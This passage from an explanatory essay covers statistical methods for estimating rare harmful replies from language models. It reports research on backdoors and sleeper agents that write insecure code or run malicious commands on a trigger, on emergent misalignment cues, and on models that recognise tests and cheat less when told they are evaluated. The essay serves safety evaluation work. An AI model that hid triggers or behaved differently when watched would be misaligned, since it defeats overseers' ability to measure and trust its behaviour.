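Adding a safety margin makes forecasts less likely to understate the risk. In the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, predictions multiplied by ten would have been at least as high as the true risk at least 86 per cent of the time. But that figure comes from 19 topics with matching test queries and may not hold for another topic. A tester could also calculate a confidence limit that allows for chance variation around the line. This would bound the risk, assuming that the tail is straight and the test has missed no dangerous kind of query.

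If a kind of query never appears among 1,000 random test queries, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that it makes up less than 0.3 per cent of use. The next 100,000 queries could still include up to 300 of that kind, and the fitted line puts no limit on how often the model would fail on them.

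## What it takes to measure the rare region directly

A tester can try to measure the rate of rare failures directly instead of inferring it from common ones. This involves changing the sampling so that rare failures come up often, counting them, and correcting for the change. The two main techniques are importance sampling and multilevel splitting. In their pure forms, neither requires partial failures to be independent or a trend to continue past the data.

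### Sampling from a worse model

In importance sampling, the tester draws replies from a second model that fails often, called the proposal model, and weights each harmful reply by how likely the real model was to write it. For a given prompt, let p(x) be the probability that the real model writes the reply x, and q(x) the probability that the proposal model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it is not. From k replies by the proposal model, the estimated failure rate is

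(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Language models suit this method, because multiplying the probabilities of a reply's tokens gives p(x) and q(x) exactly.

Suppose the proposal model writes 1,000 replies, of which 500 are harmful, and the real model was 10,000 times less likely to write each of those 500. The estimated rate of harmful replies from the real model is 0.5 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 20,000, with a standard error of about 3 per cent of that value. Sampling the real model directly would take about 20 million replies to reach the same precision.

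Averaged over many samples, the estimate is right as long as the proposal model could write every harmful reply that the real model could, but an estimate from one sample can be badly wrong. Suppose the real model also fails in a second way, once in 10,000 replies, and the proposal model fails in that way only once in a million. A sample of 1,000 replies from the proposal model would almost certainly contain no such failure, and the estimate would be a third of the true rate. About one sample in a thousand would contain one, and its weight of 100 would make the estimate nearly 700 times too high.

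Angell and colleagues made their proposal models by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations while it writes. They calculated the vector from the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless examples. Stronger steering produces more harmful replies, but the real model would be less likely to write them. The researchers therefore either let the steered model write only the first part of a reply before the real model took over, or blended the two models' token probabilities. They searched for the settings that gave the steadiest estimates.

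They tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful queries without jailbreaks. For comparison, they also drew 10,000 replies per query from each real model. When Phi-4 gave one reply per query, always choosing its most likely next token, it answered 1 per cent of the queries harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per query, it answered 27 per cent of the queries harmfully at least once. Importance sampling generally matched the rates from these large samples with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

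However, this comparison left out every query on which the real model never failed in 10,000 replies. These made up nearly three-quarters of the queries for Phi-4, and they are the ones that most need importance sampling. One of the estimates for Phi-4 is 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too small to check by counting. The counts are also imprecise, since ten harmful replies in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate from 0.5 to 1.8 per thousand.

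The method needs the model's weights and a reliable grader, and each estimate applies to one prompt. To predict the risk from other prompts, Angell and colleagues randomly divided the reworded queries mentioned earlier into two groups. They used the estimates from the smaller group to predict how likely the larger one was to contain a query above a given level of risk. The predictions were accurate, but with 25 rewordings of each request, nearly every query in the larger group had several rewordings of the same request in the smaller one.

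### Measuring each share inside the last

Multilevel splitting divides the route to a rare failure into nested events. It then multiplies the probability of the first event by the probability of each later event given the one before it, using the exact rule described earlier for the steps of a task.

The product rule for two partial failures assumes that the second failure is as common among replies with the first failure as it is among all replies. Splitting measures the second failure's rate only among replies with the first, so the measurement includes any correlation between the two.

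In the earlier example, a hidden state triggers two partial failures together. Each failure occurs in one reply in 10,000, so the product rule gives a rate of 10⁻⁸ for both. But about one in ten replies with the first failure also has the second, so the true rate is about 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵.

Getting enough replies with the first failure is difficult. Ordinary sampling would take ten million replies to find a thousand of them, and the tester could then count the hundred or so double failures directly. Splitting saves effort only if the tester has an efficient way to produce more cases inside each event.

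The usual method gives every case a score that rises as the case gets closer to failure. The tester starts with, say, 1,000 random cases, keeps the highest-scoring tenth, and makes ten copies of each. A computer then alters the copies at random. It rejects any change that takes a copy's score below the cut-off for that tenth, and accepts or rejects other changes by a rule that keeps the copies typical of cases above the cut-off. Nine rounds reach an event with a probability of 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. If the altered copies are effectively independent, the standard error is about 28 per cent of the estimated probability. Ordinary sampling would need about 12 billion cases to match that precision.

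*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies this to the activations of the small models that Wu and Hilton studied. The score is the margin by which the target token exceeds the most likely other token, so the model outputs the target when the score is positive. To keep the altered activations realistic, the method compares them with a probability distribution fitted to real ones.

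That distribution treats the coordinates of an activation as independent after rescaling, just as Quadratic Logit Decomposition assumes its two parts are independent. The multiplication is exact for this distribution, which only approximates the real activations. The paper acknowledges this and attributes some severe underestimates, most visibly on hexadecimal strings, to a poor fit in the tails.

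These tests had the best ground truth of any of the 2026 experiments on language models, with true rates counted from 4.3 billion inputs. But a token with a rate of one in a billion would appear only about four times in that sample, so the count leaves its true rate uncertain by about half.

### Learning a score from examples

Whole replies have no obvious score that rises steadily towards harm. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns one from labelled examples. A neural network turns each case into a list of numbers, and the score measures how close that list is to the lists for known failures.

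They first tried this on images of handwritten digits, estimating how often a classifier misread them after slight random alterations. For the ground truth, they tested a million alterations per image and found an average error rate of about one in 250. The best version of the method was off by 0.3 per cent of that rate on average, while a conventional splitting method overestimated it by a factor of 2.4. This is good evidence for the learned score, but failures that happen once in 250 tries are easy to count without splitting.

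The experiment on jailbreaks is less convincing. An automated attacker held conversations of up to 20 turns with Llama 3.1 8B and succeeded 5 to 25 per cent of the time, depending on the turn. Wang and colleagues then made success rare by multiplying these rates by an assumed share of attackers among all users, such as one in a thousand. Their estimates differed from these reference rates by 2.6 per cent on average, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28 per cent. The method also needed a correction factor measured on labelled jailbreaks. When the style of attack changed, the error was about 42 per cent with the old factor, compared with 3 per cent with a newly fitted one.

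Wang and colleagues also prove that, if each measured share is not too high on average, the estimate is at most 1/δ times the true rate of the event being scored, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. At 95 per cent confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true rate. To show that a model is safe, a developer instead needs a limit on how far the estimate could fall below the true rate.

Both techniques depend on reaching some failures. Importance sampling returns zero if the proposal model never fails, and splitting stalls if the score doesn't improve on the way to failure. A model that misbehaves only after one exact string of characters might give no sign that a string is nearly correct.

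### A trend between two models

In a forum report, Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe model, but extrapolate from it instead of reweighting its replies. They took Qwen 3 4B and a copy from which someone had removed the internal direction associated with refusing. At every token they blended the two models' scores, weighting the original by α and the copy by 1 − α. They found that the logarithm of the blend's rate of compliance with a harmful request fell roughly in a straight line as α rose, once that rate was well below 100 per cent. They fitted the line where compliance was common enough to measure and extended it to α = 1, the original model.

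To get a ground truth, they sampled 100,000 replies per prompt from the original model. Among prompts on which it had not complied in 100 replies, they tested how well each method could pick out those on which it complied at least once in 100,000. Their method did as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies.

That saving applies to ranking prompts by risk, which is easier than estimating their failure rates. The method also beat importance sampling, but Pernice and Aranguri used the altered copy as the proposal model without the refinements that Angell and colleagues had found useful. They say the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere. Their method is therefore closer to a one-sided sideband fit than to a direct measurement, although the blends with α near 1 are very similar to the model of interest.

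### What the new certificates cover

All the methods so far produce estimates. Several papers from 2026 offer limits on a failure rate instead, but they limit different things.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate a lower limit on the rate of harmful replies to a single prompt. The possible replies form a tree that branches at every token, and the model gives each branch a known probability. A program searches for harmful branches and adds up their probabilities. Unexplored branches could only increase the total, so the true rate is at least that high. This method needs no random sampling or confidence level. For an upper limit, they use independent random replies and the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method related to the rule of three.

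For one harmful request to a small Llama model, the lower limit was 4 × 10⁻⁷ and the upper limit was 5 per cent, over 100,000 times higher. The upper limit was high because the computing budget of 1,000 tokens allowed only about 70 replies. A larger sample would lower it, but only as fast as the rule of three allows. The search for harmful branches cannot lower it at all, because the search can prove that a model is not perfectly safe but not that failures are rare.

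The limits also depend on the sampling settings and the definition of harm. Lowering the same model's temperature from 1.0 to 0.2, which makes its word choices less random, reduced the lower limit to 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. In several tests, Nazeri and colleagues counted any reply that contained a listed word as harmful, even if it also warned against the activity. They leave limits for a whole distribution of prompts to future work.

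In *C-SafeGen*, Kang, Chen and Li (2026) set an upper limit on the average risk across prompts. Their system checks a reply as the model writes it, and goes back to rewrite any statement that a separate guardrail model flags as unsafe. They measure the average risk on a set of calibration prompts and use it to calculate a limit that holds, with a chosen confidence, for prompts from the same distribution. If the guardrail gave all N calibration replies a risk of zero, the 95 per cent limit would be about 3/N, by the rule of three.

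In one set of tests, Kang and colleagues aimed to keep the average risk below 10 per cent, and every configuration they tried did so. But 10 per cent is far above the rates that make sidebands attractive. The limit also applies to risk as the guardrail scores it. It doesn't cover harm that the guardrail can't recognise, or attacks unlike those in the calibration set.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate for regulators. A public authority would set the acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs to cover, and the developer would have to show that the system meets that rate. For each sampled input, the developer makes many small random changes and records the highest confidence the system gives to a wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, possibly after a transformation, the developer uses it to calculate how often a wrong answer would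 cross the threshold. This calculation again extrapolates from common values to rare ones, and it depends on the normal distribution fitting the tail.

On networks of about 300 neurons, where an exact calculation is possible, the results were within 1 per cent of it. For language models with random typing errors in the input, the scores often failed the test for normality. The estimates were still close to exact counts in two cases, but the failure rates were 5 or 6 per cent, so those cases provide little evidence about rare failures. Levy and Perl accept that no formal certificate is possible when the scores fail the test. They also exclude deliberate attacks and inputs outside the agreed range, and warn that random sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

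Their main example is an automatic braking system that may fail no more than once in a billion hours, but they have not measured a certificate for such a system. They recommend calculating the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can be from the true average. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ and 99 per cent confidence, it requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples. The rule of three, adjusted to 99 per cent confidence, would require 4.6 billion.

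### Why testing alone runs out

Long before language models, aircraft makers commonly had to keep catastrophic failures below one per billion flight hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a claim that a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

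They also considered extrapolating from earlier versions of a program. As testers removed six bugs from one program, its failure rate fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008, roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability once 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. Running several separately written programs together doesn't solve the problem either, because at these failure rates no feasible experiment can show that the programs fail independently.

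Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested on each one quickly. At one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, testing takes 16 days. Chatbot developers can also save time by running thousands of copies in parallel. But Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it, which is also true when an expert has to judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful.

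Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different argument. Debugging removes the most frequent faults first, so each further improvement takes longer. In one command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

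Littlewood and Strigini also give a reason to distrust sidebands in software. A bridge tends to fail under too much load, so engineers can learn from how it behaves under smaller loads. Software fails because of particular combinations of events, and they conclude that "continuity assumptions cannot be used in validating software". Language models may be more continuous than the programs they had in mind, since similar prompts often produce similar replies. But rewording prompts for Phi-4 showed that failure rates can still change enormously between prompts with the same meaning.

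A long run without failures provides only limited reassurance. If a tester initially considers all low failure rates equally likely and then sees n queries without a failure, Bayes's theorem gives only about an even chance that the next n queries will also produce none.

### Starting with some confidence

Few testers start with no idea of the failure rate. They may know how the developer built the system, how similar systems performed, or what a sideband estimate predicts. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results, but it normally needs a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify a prior in that much detail, and for very rare failures the details can determine the answer.

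In 2011, Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and colleagues proposed a more cautious approach, now known as conservative Bayesian inference. The tester states only the beliefs they can defend, then uses the least favourable prior distribution consistent with those beliefs.

Suppose the tester is confident to a degree θ that the failure rate is no higher than ε, and wants to show that it is below a larger value, p. The least favourable prior puts all of θ at exactly ε, and the rest just above p, where a dangerous model is most likely to pass the test. After n tests without a failure, the tester's confidence that the rate is below p is at least

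θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In the invented four-cell example, the sideband estimate for grave, unpressed requests was 10⁻⁷, and the developer would release the model if the true rate was below 10⁻⁶. Ignoring chance variation in the counts, the true rate is no higher than the estimate if the interaction factor κ is at most 1. The table shows how many clean tests in cell A the tester would need to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁶.

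| Confidence beforehand that κ is at most 1 | Clean tests needed in cell A |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 95% | none |

The rule of three would require 3 million tests. A tester who is 90 per cent sure of the sideband assumption therefore needs only about a quarter as many, while one who is 50 per cent sure needs just as many. The comparison is loose, because a Bayesian degree of belief is different from a classical confidence level. In the last row, the claim depends entirely on the prior belief, and the tester wouldn't have to look at cell A at all.

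For conventional software, a prior belief that the program contains no faults may be plausible if the program is short and engineers have checked it mathematically. That belief is harder to defend for a language model. Nazeri and colleagues point out that the model samples its words at random, so the probability of a harmful reply is rarely exactly zero.

Conservative Bayesian inference protects the tester from an overconfident choice of prior distribution, but not from an overconfident θ. Closure tests could support a θ of 90 per cent if κ had repeatedly been at or below 1 for similar models, prompts and failure rates. Tests on more frequent failures would provide weaker support, because κ can rise as failures become rarer.

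## Failures that neighbouring inputs do not reveal

Trusting a sideband estimate in advance is a serious mistake if some mechanism makes the model fail only in the signal region, where the tester hoped to avoid counting failures.

### Two models with identical sidebands

Cell A, one of the four in the invented example, contains grave requests from users who don't press. Suppose two models, M₀ and M₁, behave identically on every prompt outside A. Inside A, M₀ never fails and M₁ gives a harmful reply to every prompt, so their failure rates there are 0 and 1.

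A tester may send any number of prompts to B, C and D, choosing each one after reading the earlier replies. Both models are equally likely to produce any given series of replies, so any formula the tester applies to those replies gives estimates with the same distribution for both models. An estimate of e is off by e for M₀ and by 1 − e for M₁. These errors add up to 1, so the average error is at least a half for at least one of the models.

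The same problem applies to upper limits on the failure rate. Suppose a method gives a limit at or above the true rate at least 95 per cent of the time, whatever the model. For M₁, it must return a limit of 1 at least 95 per cent of the time, because any lower limit would be wrong. The sideband data from M₀ look the same, so the method must return 1 just as often for M₀, which never fails in A. Sideband data alone can therefore never support a useful certificate, however much the tester collects.

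One prompt in A would expose M₁. A more realistic version fails only when a prompt in A contains some rare feature, called a trigger. To rule out that version, the tester must again rely on the rule of three, and the sidebands can't improve on it.

This argument assumes that the tester sees only replies. M₀ and M₁ have different weights, so someone who inspects the weights might be able to tell them apart.

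### Backdoors that nobody can find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's output when the input contains a trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays another company to train a loan-approval program. A dishonest company can build in a backdoor and sell applicants tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

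The company can build it using digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone can check one. The company adds a checker that treats part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the program's answer. Ordinary applications almost never contain a valid signature, so the bank's tests give the same results as before.

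Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can do this to any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories. Without the key, nobody can find, in any feasible amount of time, even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes, as does much of modern cryptography, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Unlike the two-model argument, this theorem also covers testers who may try any input, including those in A.

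Someone who read the program's code could still notice the checker. But for some networks with one hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to hide a backdoor even from people who have all the weights and the training data. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed algorithm but draws the first layer's weights, which should be random, from a distribution with a secret pattern in it. Detecting the pattern would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are too hard for any computer. With the key, the trainer can flip the network's answer to any input by changing the input slightly. No efficient test can therefore certify that a network of this kind is free of such weaknesses, because a test that passed the honest networks would also pass the backdoored ones.

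Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended this to deeper networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix. The altered weights are so similar statistically to unaltered ones that even unlimited computing power would barely help tell them apart. Unlike the earlier backdoors, theirs makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output. They also point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger attacks than the key provides.

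These theorems show what a malicious trainer can do, but not how often training without an attacker produces a hidden trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study backdoors as an analogy for a model that learns to cooperate only when it finds signs that it is in training. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their cryptographic construction, but find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obscure in a less formal sense. Developers also have the training data and a record of training, which might be enough to find the trigger.

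Even a deliberate attacker can't always use cryptography. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through its training labels. He proves that if such an attacker can install a trigger rule, a defender can reconstruct it from the same number of labelled examples by repeating the attacker's training. In experiments on four language models, the attacker couldn't install a rule designed to be cryptographically hard to learn, and the defender couldn't reconstruct it. But reconstructing a trigger rule requires examples of the trigger, which a tester with only sideband data doesn't have.

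Data from other inputs can also help check a suspicious input. Christiano and colleagues describe a game in which a defender receives a function and one input, and must decide whether that input is a trigger, meaning one where an attacker has altered the function. If the attacker chose the trigger, the original and altered functions could swap roles, and the defender could only guess. If the trigger is random and the alteration affects few enough inputs, a defender with unlimited computing time can predict the original output from the function's behaviour on other inputs and flag a mismatch, much as a physicist compares a predicted background with an observed count. This method could protect a model in use, but it needs the suspicious input, so it can't give a failure rate before release.

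### Behaviour planted on purpose

Researchers have built real models that resemble M₁. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents" that wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year and code with security holes when it gave the next. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the team could not reliably remove this behaviour by training on good examples, by reinforcement learning or by adversarial training (searching for prompts that cause bad behaviour and training against it). In some settings, adversarial training made the models recognise the trigger more precisely, so that near misses set off the behaviour less often. This is about the worst possible outcome for someone relying on sidebands, because the training reduced failures near the signal region and left those inside it.

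Planting such behaviour takes little data. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a model trained on 2,400 examples, made from 1,200 ordinary instructions, to replace its answer with a fixed phrase when a message began with the trigger.

A planted behaviour rarely appears without its trigger. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports testing 75 models with such behaviour, each on 1,000 prompts without the trigger. Fifty-nine never showed the behaviour, and none showed it more than five times.

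*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes planting a behaviour by altering 0.1 per cent of a model's pretraining text. The model learned to run a malicious command, and kept doing so after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the attack worked about 92 per cent of the time when the trigger was an ordinary part of the user's request, and 10 per cent of the time when it was a rare string in an unrelated task. With only 2,500 altered documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts, though this figure comes from a single training run.

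Later training can weaken planted behaviour. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning substantially weakened a backdoor in software-engineering agents, but an attacker who prepared the model beforehand could make the backdoor last longer.

### Triggers that nobody chose

A trigger can also arise as a side effect of training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on harmful examples, and usually on harmless ones too. They then asked the models open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without a cue that resembled the harmful examples. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers, such as praising violence or offering dangerous advice.

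| Training | Model | Standard questions | With a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4 to 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.4% |

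The cues were harmless in themselves. For the model trained on recipes, the cue was a mention of fishing or the sea, and for those trained on a mixture with insecure code, it was an instruction to format the answer as Python code. In the last row, training on good conversations helped, but the model was still about ten times as likely to misbehave with the cue as without it.

Dubiński and colleagues showed that a trigger can arise without anyone designing it, and that standard tests can miss it. Their results do not show how common such triggers are in released models, because the researchers added the harmful data deliberately. Any harmful examples that slip into a real developer's training data would also be mixed with far more good ones.

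### Models that recognise tests

Signs that a prompt is a test are especially troublesome cues because they may be present in every sideband. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to decide whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from recognising almost no tests to nearly matching American models within months.

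A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 25 models, in which only five complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1 per cent between settings.

However, at least one recent model seems to react strongly to being told that a task is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that invited cheating. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent after the researcher added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57 to 53 per cent. These results are tentative because they come from one task and a few days' work.

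Anthropic audited the related Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal activity. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the auditors concluded that in 43 per cent of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. As cheema rightly complains, Anthropic gives little indication of whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites some evidence from an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes became more likely to misbehave when Anthropic suppressed its internal recognition of tests.

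Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in both settings, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved them in opposite directions.

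Test recognition can bias the ABCD estimate of failures in real use. Let s be the failure rate in tests divided by the failure rate in real use. If s is the same in every cell, the estimate is the true value multiplied by s × s / s = s. With Fable 5.2's figures, s would be about 0.2 and the estimate five times too low. A closure test would not reveal the error, because the prediction and the count would both be five times too low.

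If s differs between cells, the factor becomes s_B × s_C / s_D. Suppose the model recognises the tests in B and C, where s is 0.2, but not those in D, where s is 1. The estimate is then 25 times too low.

Such differences are plausible. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to print a special symbol whenever it recognised a test. Without further instructions, it printed the symbol for 91 per cent of questions from one exam-style benchmark but for none of the harmful requests in a well-known set.

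Adding more cells or prompts doesn't solve the problem if they all look like tests, because the sidebands and validation regions then share a feature that real use lacks. Physicists don't have this difficulty, because protons collide the same way whether or not anyone plans to look at the results.

### What counts as a neighbour

Physicists can arrange events by mass, and they often have a theory of why the background should change smoothly with mass. Prompts have no such natural order. A tester could measure the distance between two prompts by how many words differ, how close their meanings are, or how similar the model's internal activations are, and two prompts can be very close by one of these measures and very far apart by another.

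The choice matters because a bound needs a limit on how fast the failure rate changes with distance. Suppose a tester assumes that the failure rates of two prompts a distance d apart differ by at most a factor of e^(Ld), for some constant L. If a sideband prompt fails at rate p, a prompt at distance d from it then fails at a rate of at most p × e^(Ld). The factor e^(Ld) plays the same role as the limit K on the interaction factor, and the tester has to justify L just as they would K.

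Similarity in meaning between two inputs does little to limit how much their failure rates can differ. Rewording one harmful request to Phi-4, as described earlier, hardly changed its meaning but raised the failure rate by a factor of about 190,000.

Similarity of wording isn't reliable either. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that gave it the persona of Adolf Hitler, along with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the resulting models claimed to be Hitler almost every time when tested with the instruction, and rarely or never without it. Some also did so when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters, although this instruction shares most of its words with the original and has the opposite meaning.

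For any trigger, some measure of distance puts the prompts containing it far from all others, but the tester would have to know the trigger to choose that measure.

Developers can instead force a model to give similar answers to neighbouring inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse smoothing, which replaces a model's answer with the average of its answers to many slightly altered copies of the input. Even if a dishonest trainer built the model, the averaged answer can't change sharply within a chosen distance. It also stays accurate if the correct answers change smoothly. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that defenders can remove a backdoor without detecting it when the correct answers have certain kinds of structure. Smoothing suits images because slight noise rarely changes what they show. It is harder to apply to text, where adding the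 word "not" can reverse the correct answer.

### Looking for warning signs

M₁ is an extreme case, and natural failures may well show signs on neighbouring inputs. An attacker wants a trigger that nobody will hit by accident, but a trigger that arises in training is probably broader. For example, a tester who tried enough topics on the model trained on fish recipes would eventually have mentioned the sea.

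Even planted behaviour sometimes appears without its trigger, as it did at least once in 16 of the 75 models tested. But 20 prompts accounted for all of these cases, and most of those prompts asked the model to transform some text, for example by decoding a cipher. A tester would have had no reason to regard them as neighbours of the trigger. Such cases can also warn a tester that the behaviour exists, but they don't show how often it occurs when the trigger is present. A model that misbehaves on 0.5 per cent of prompts without the trigger might do so on 1 per cent or all of the prompts that contain it.

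Internal measurements might expose a mechanism before it acts. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that, applied to a sleeper agent, ranked a group of phrases resembling the trigger above all others. None of those phrases set off the behaviour, so a tester who read only the replies would have noticed nothing. This is good evidence that a model's internals can contain traces that don't appear in its outputs, although the method identifies a suspicious area rather than a failure rate.

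Detecting test recognition from a model's internal activations has proved harder. Donnelly and colleagues' model had learned to print the special symbol and not to mention tests in its written reasoning. They tried three kinds of tool for reading its activations, and none reliably predicted when the symbol would appear. They consider this an easy case because the model relied on obvious signs of a test.

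Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that a simple measurement of the activations in six open models could distinguish whole sets of test prompts from real conversations fairly well. But for individual prompts, the measurement had almost no correlation with whether the model mentioned being tested.

Reading a model's reasoning isn't a dependable substitute. Donnelly and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after each interaction whether it had been a test. Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent of tests, up from 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5, but it said without being asked that it was being tested in only 2.3 per cent of cases, down from 11 per cent.

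Hilton suggests combining internal measurements with deliberately vague inputs. In the earlier 2032 example, testers could randomise the names and other details in their forged documents, so that at least some combinations would convince the model. If ARC's structural methods worked on large language models, testers could then use them to estimate how often the trigger would occur.

Drawing tests from real use is the most practical remedy, because it removes many of the artificial features that models use to recognise tests. According to Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI is also starting to track the gap between tests and real use directly.

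Using real conversations doesn't remove every cue, however. Donnelly and colleagues' model printed its symbol for about 8 per cent of them. Li and colleagues also tested having another model rewrite the end of a real conversation. Even after they replaced the last nine messages, models' judgements of whether the conversation was a test depended on which company's model had written the original.

Rare triggers remain rare even in realistic test inputs, and no sample of past conversations can include a trigger that has yet to occur, such as a future date or a news event.

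## Whether frequent minor events have predicted rare serious ones

Researchers deliberately created most of the hidden triggers described in the last section, so these examples leave open how often serious failures in ordinary use share causes with minor ones. Safety engineers have argued about the same question for nearly a century.

### Heinrich's triangle

In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every major injury at work there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. The ratio became famous in workplace safety, and people usually draw it as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many safety managers concluded that reducing the common accidents at the bottom would also reduce the rare ones at the top.

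Heinrich's ratio is itself poorly supported. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, Fred Manuele pointed out in 2002 that Heinrich had revised the ratio in later editions of his book without explaining why. Other researchers have since published triangles with different ratios, often by pooling accidents from many workplaces.

A ratio pooled across workplaces can be accurate but fail to predict major injuries at individual sites. If an office block had 290 minor injuries and no major ones, and an explosives factory had ten major injuries and no minor ones, their combined figures would match Heinrich's ratio of 29 minor injuries to 1 major injury exactly. But counting minor injuries at either site would not help a manager predict major ones.

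Later tests gave mixed results. Onwuka (2020) describes a study of industrial accidents in Chile, which concluded that Heinrich's relationship between major and minor accidents was statistically invalid in every sector. In 2017, Yorio and Moore examined 13 years of records from more than 25,000 American mining sites. Their results did not match Heinrich's figures either, as Onwuka notes, but sites with more minor incidents were more likely to have a death.

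These findings are compatible. A badly run mine probably has more accidents of every kind, so minor incidents can help an inspector identify the more dangerous mines. Predicting how many people will die at a particular mine is harder, because that requires a stable ratio between minor incidents and deaths.

### A refinery with improving injury rates

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid escaped through a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to collect such discharges, and its vapour exploded. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports that the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, and that all the dead were in or near trailers, some of which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

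EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* reports that improving injury rates at the refinery gave BP's executives a false sense of security. Meanwhile, budget cuts had reduced the number of operators and the money for training, and attempts to replace the 1950s drum had failed because of the cost.

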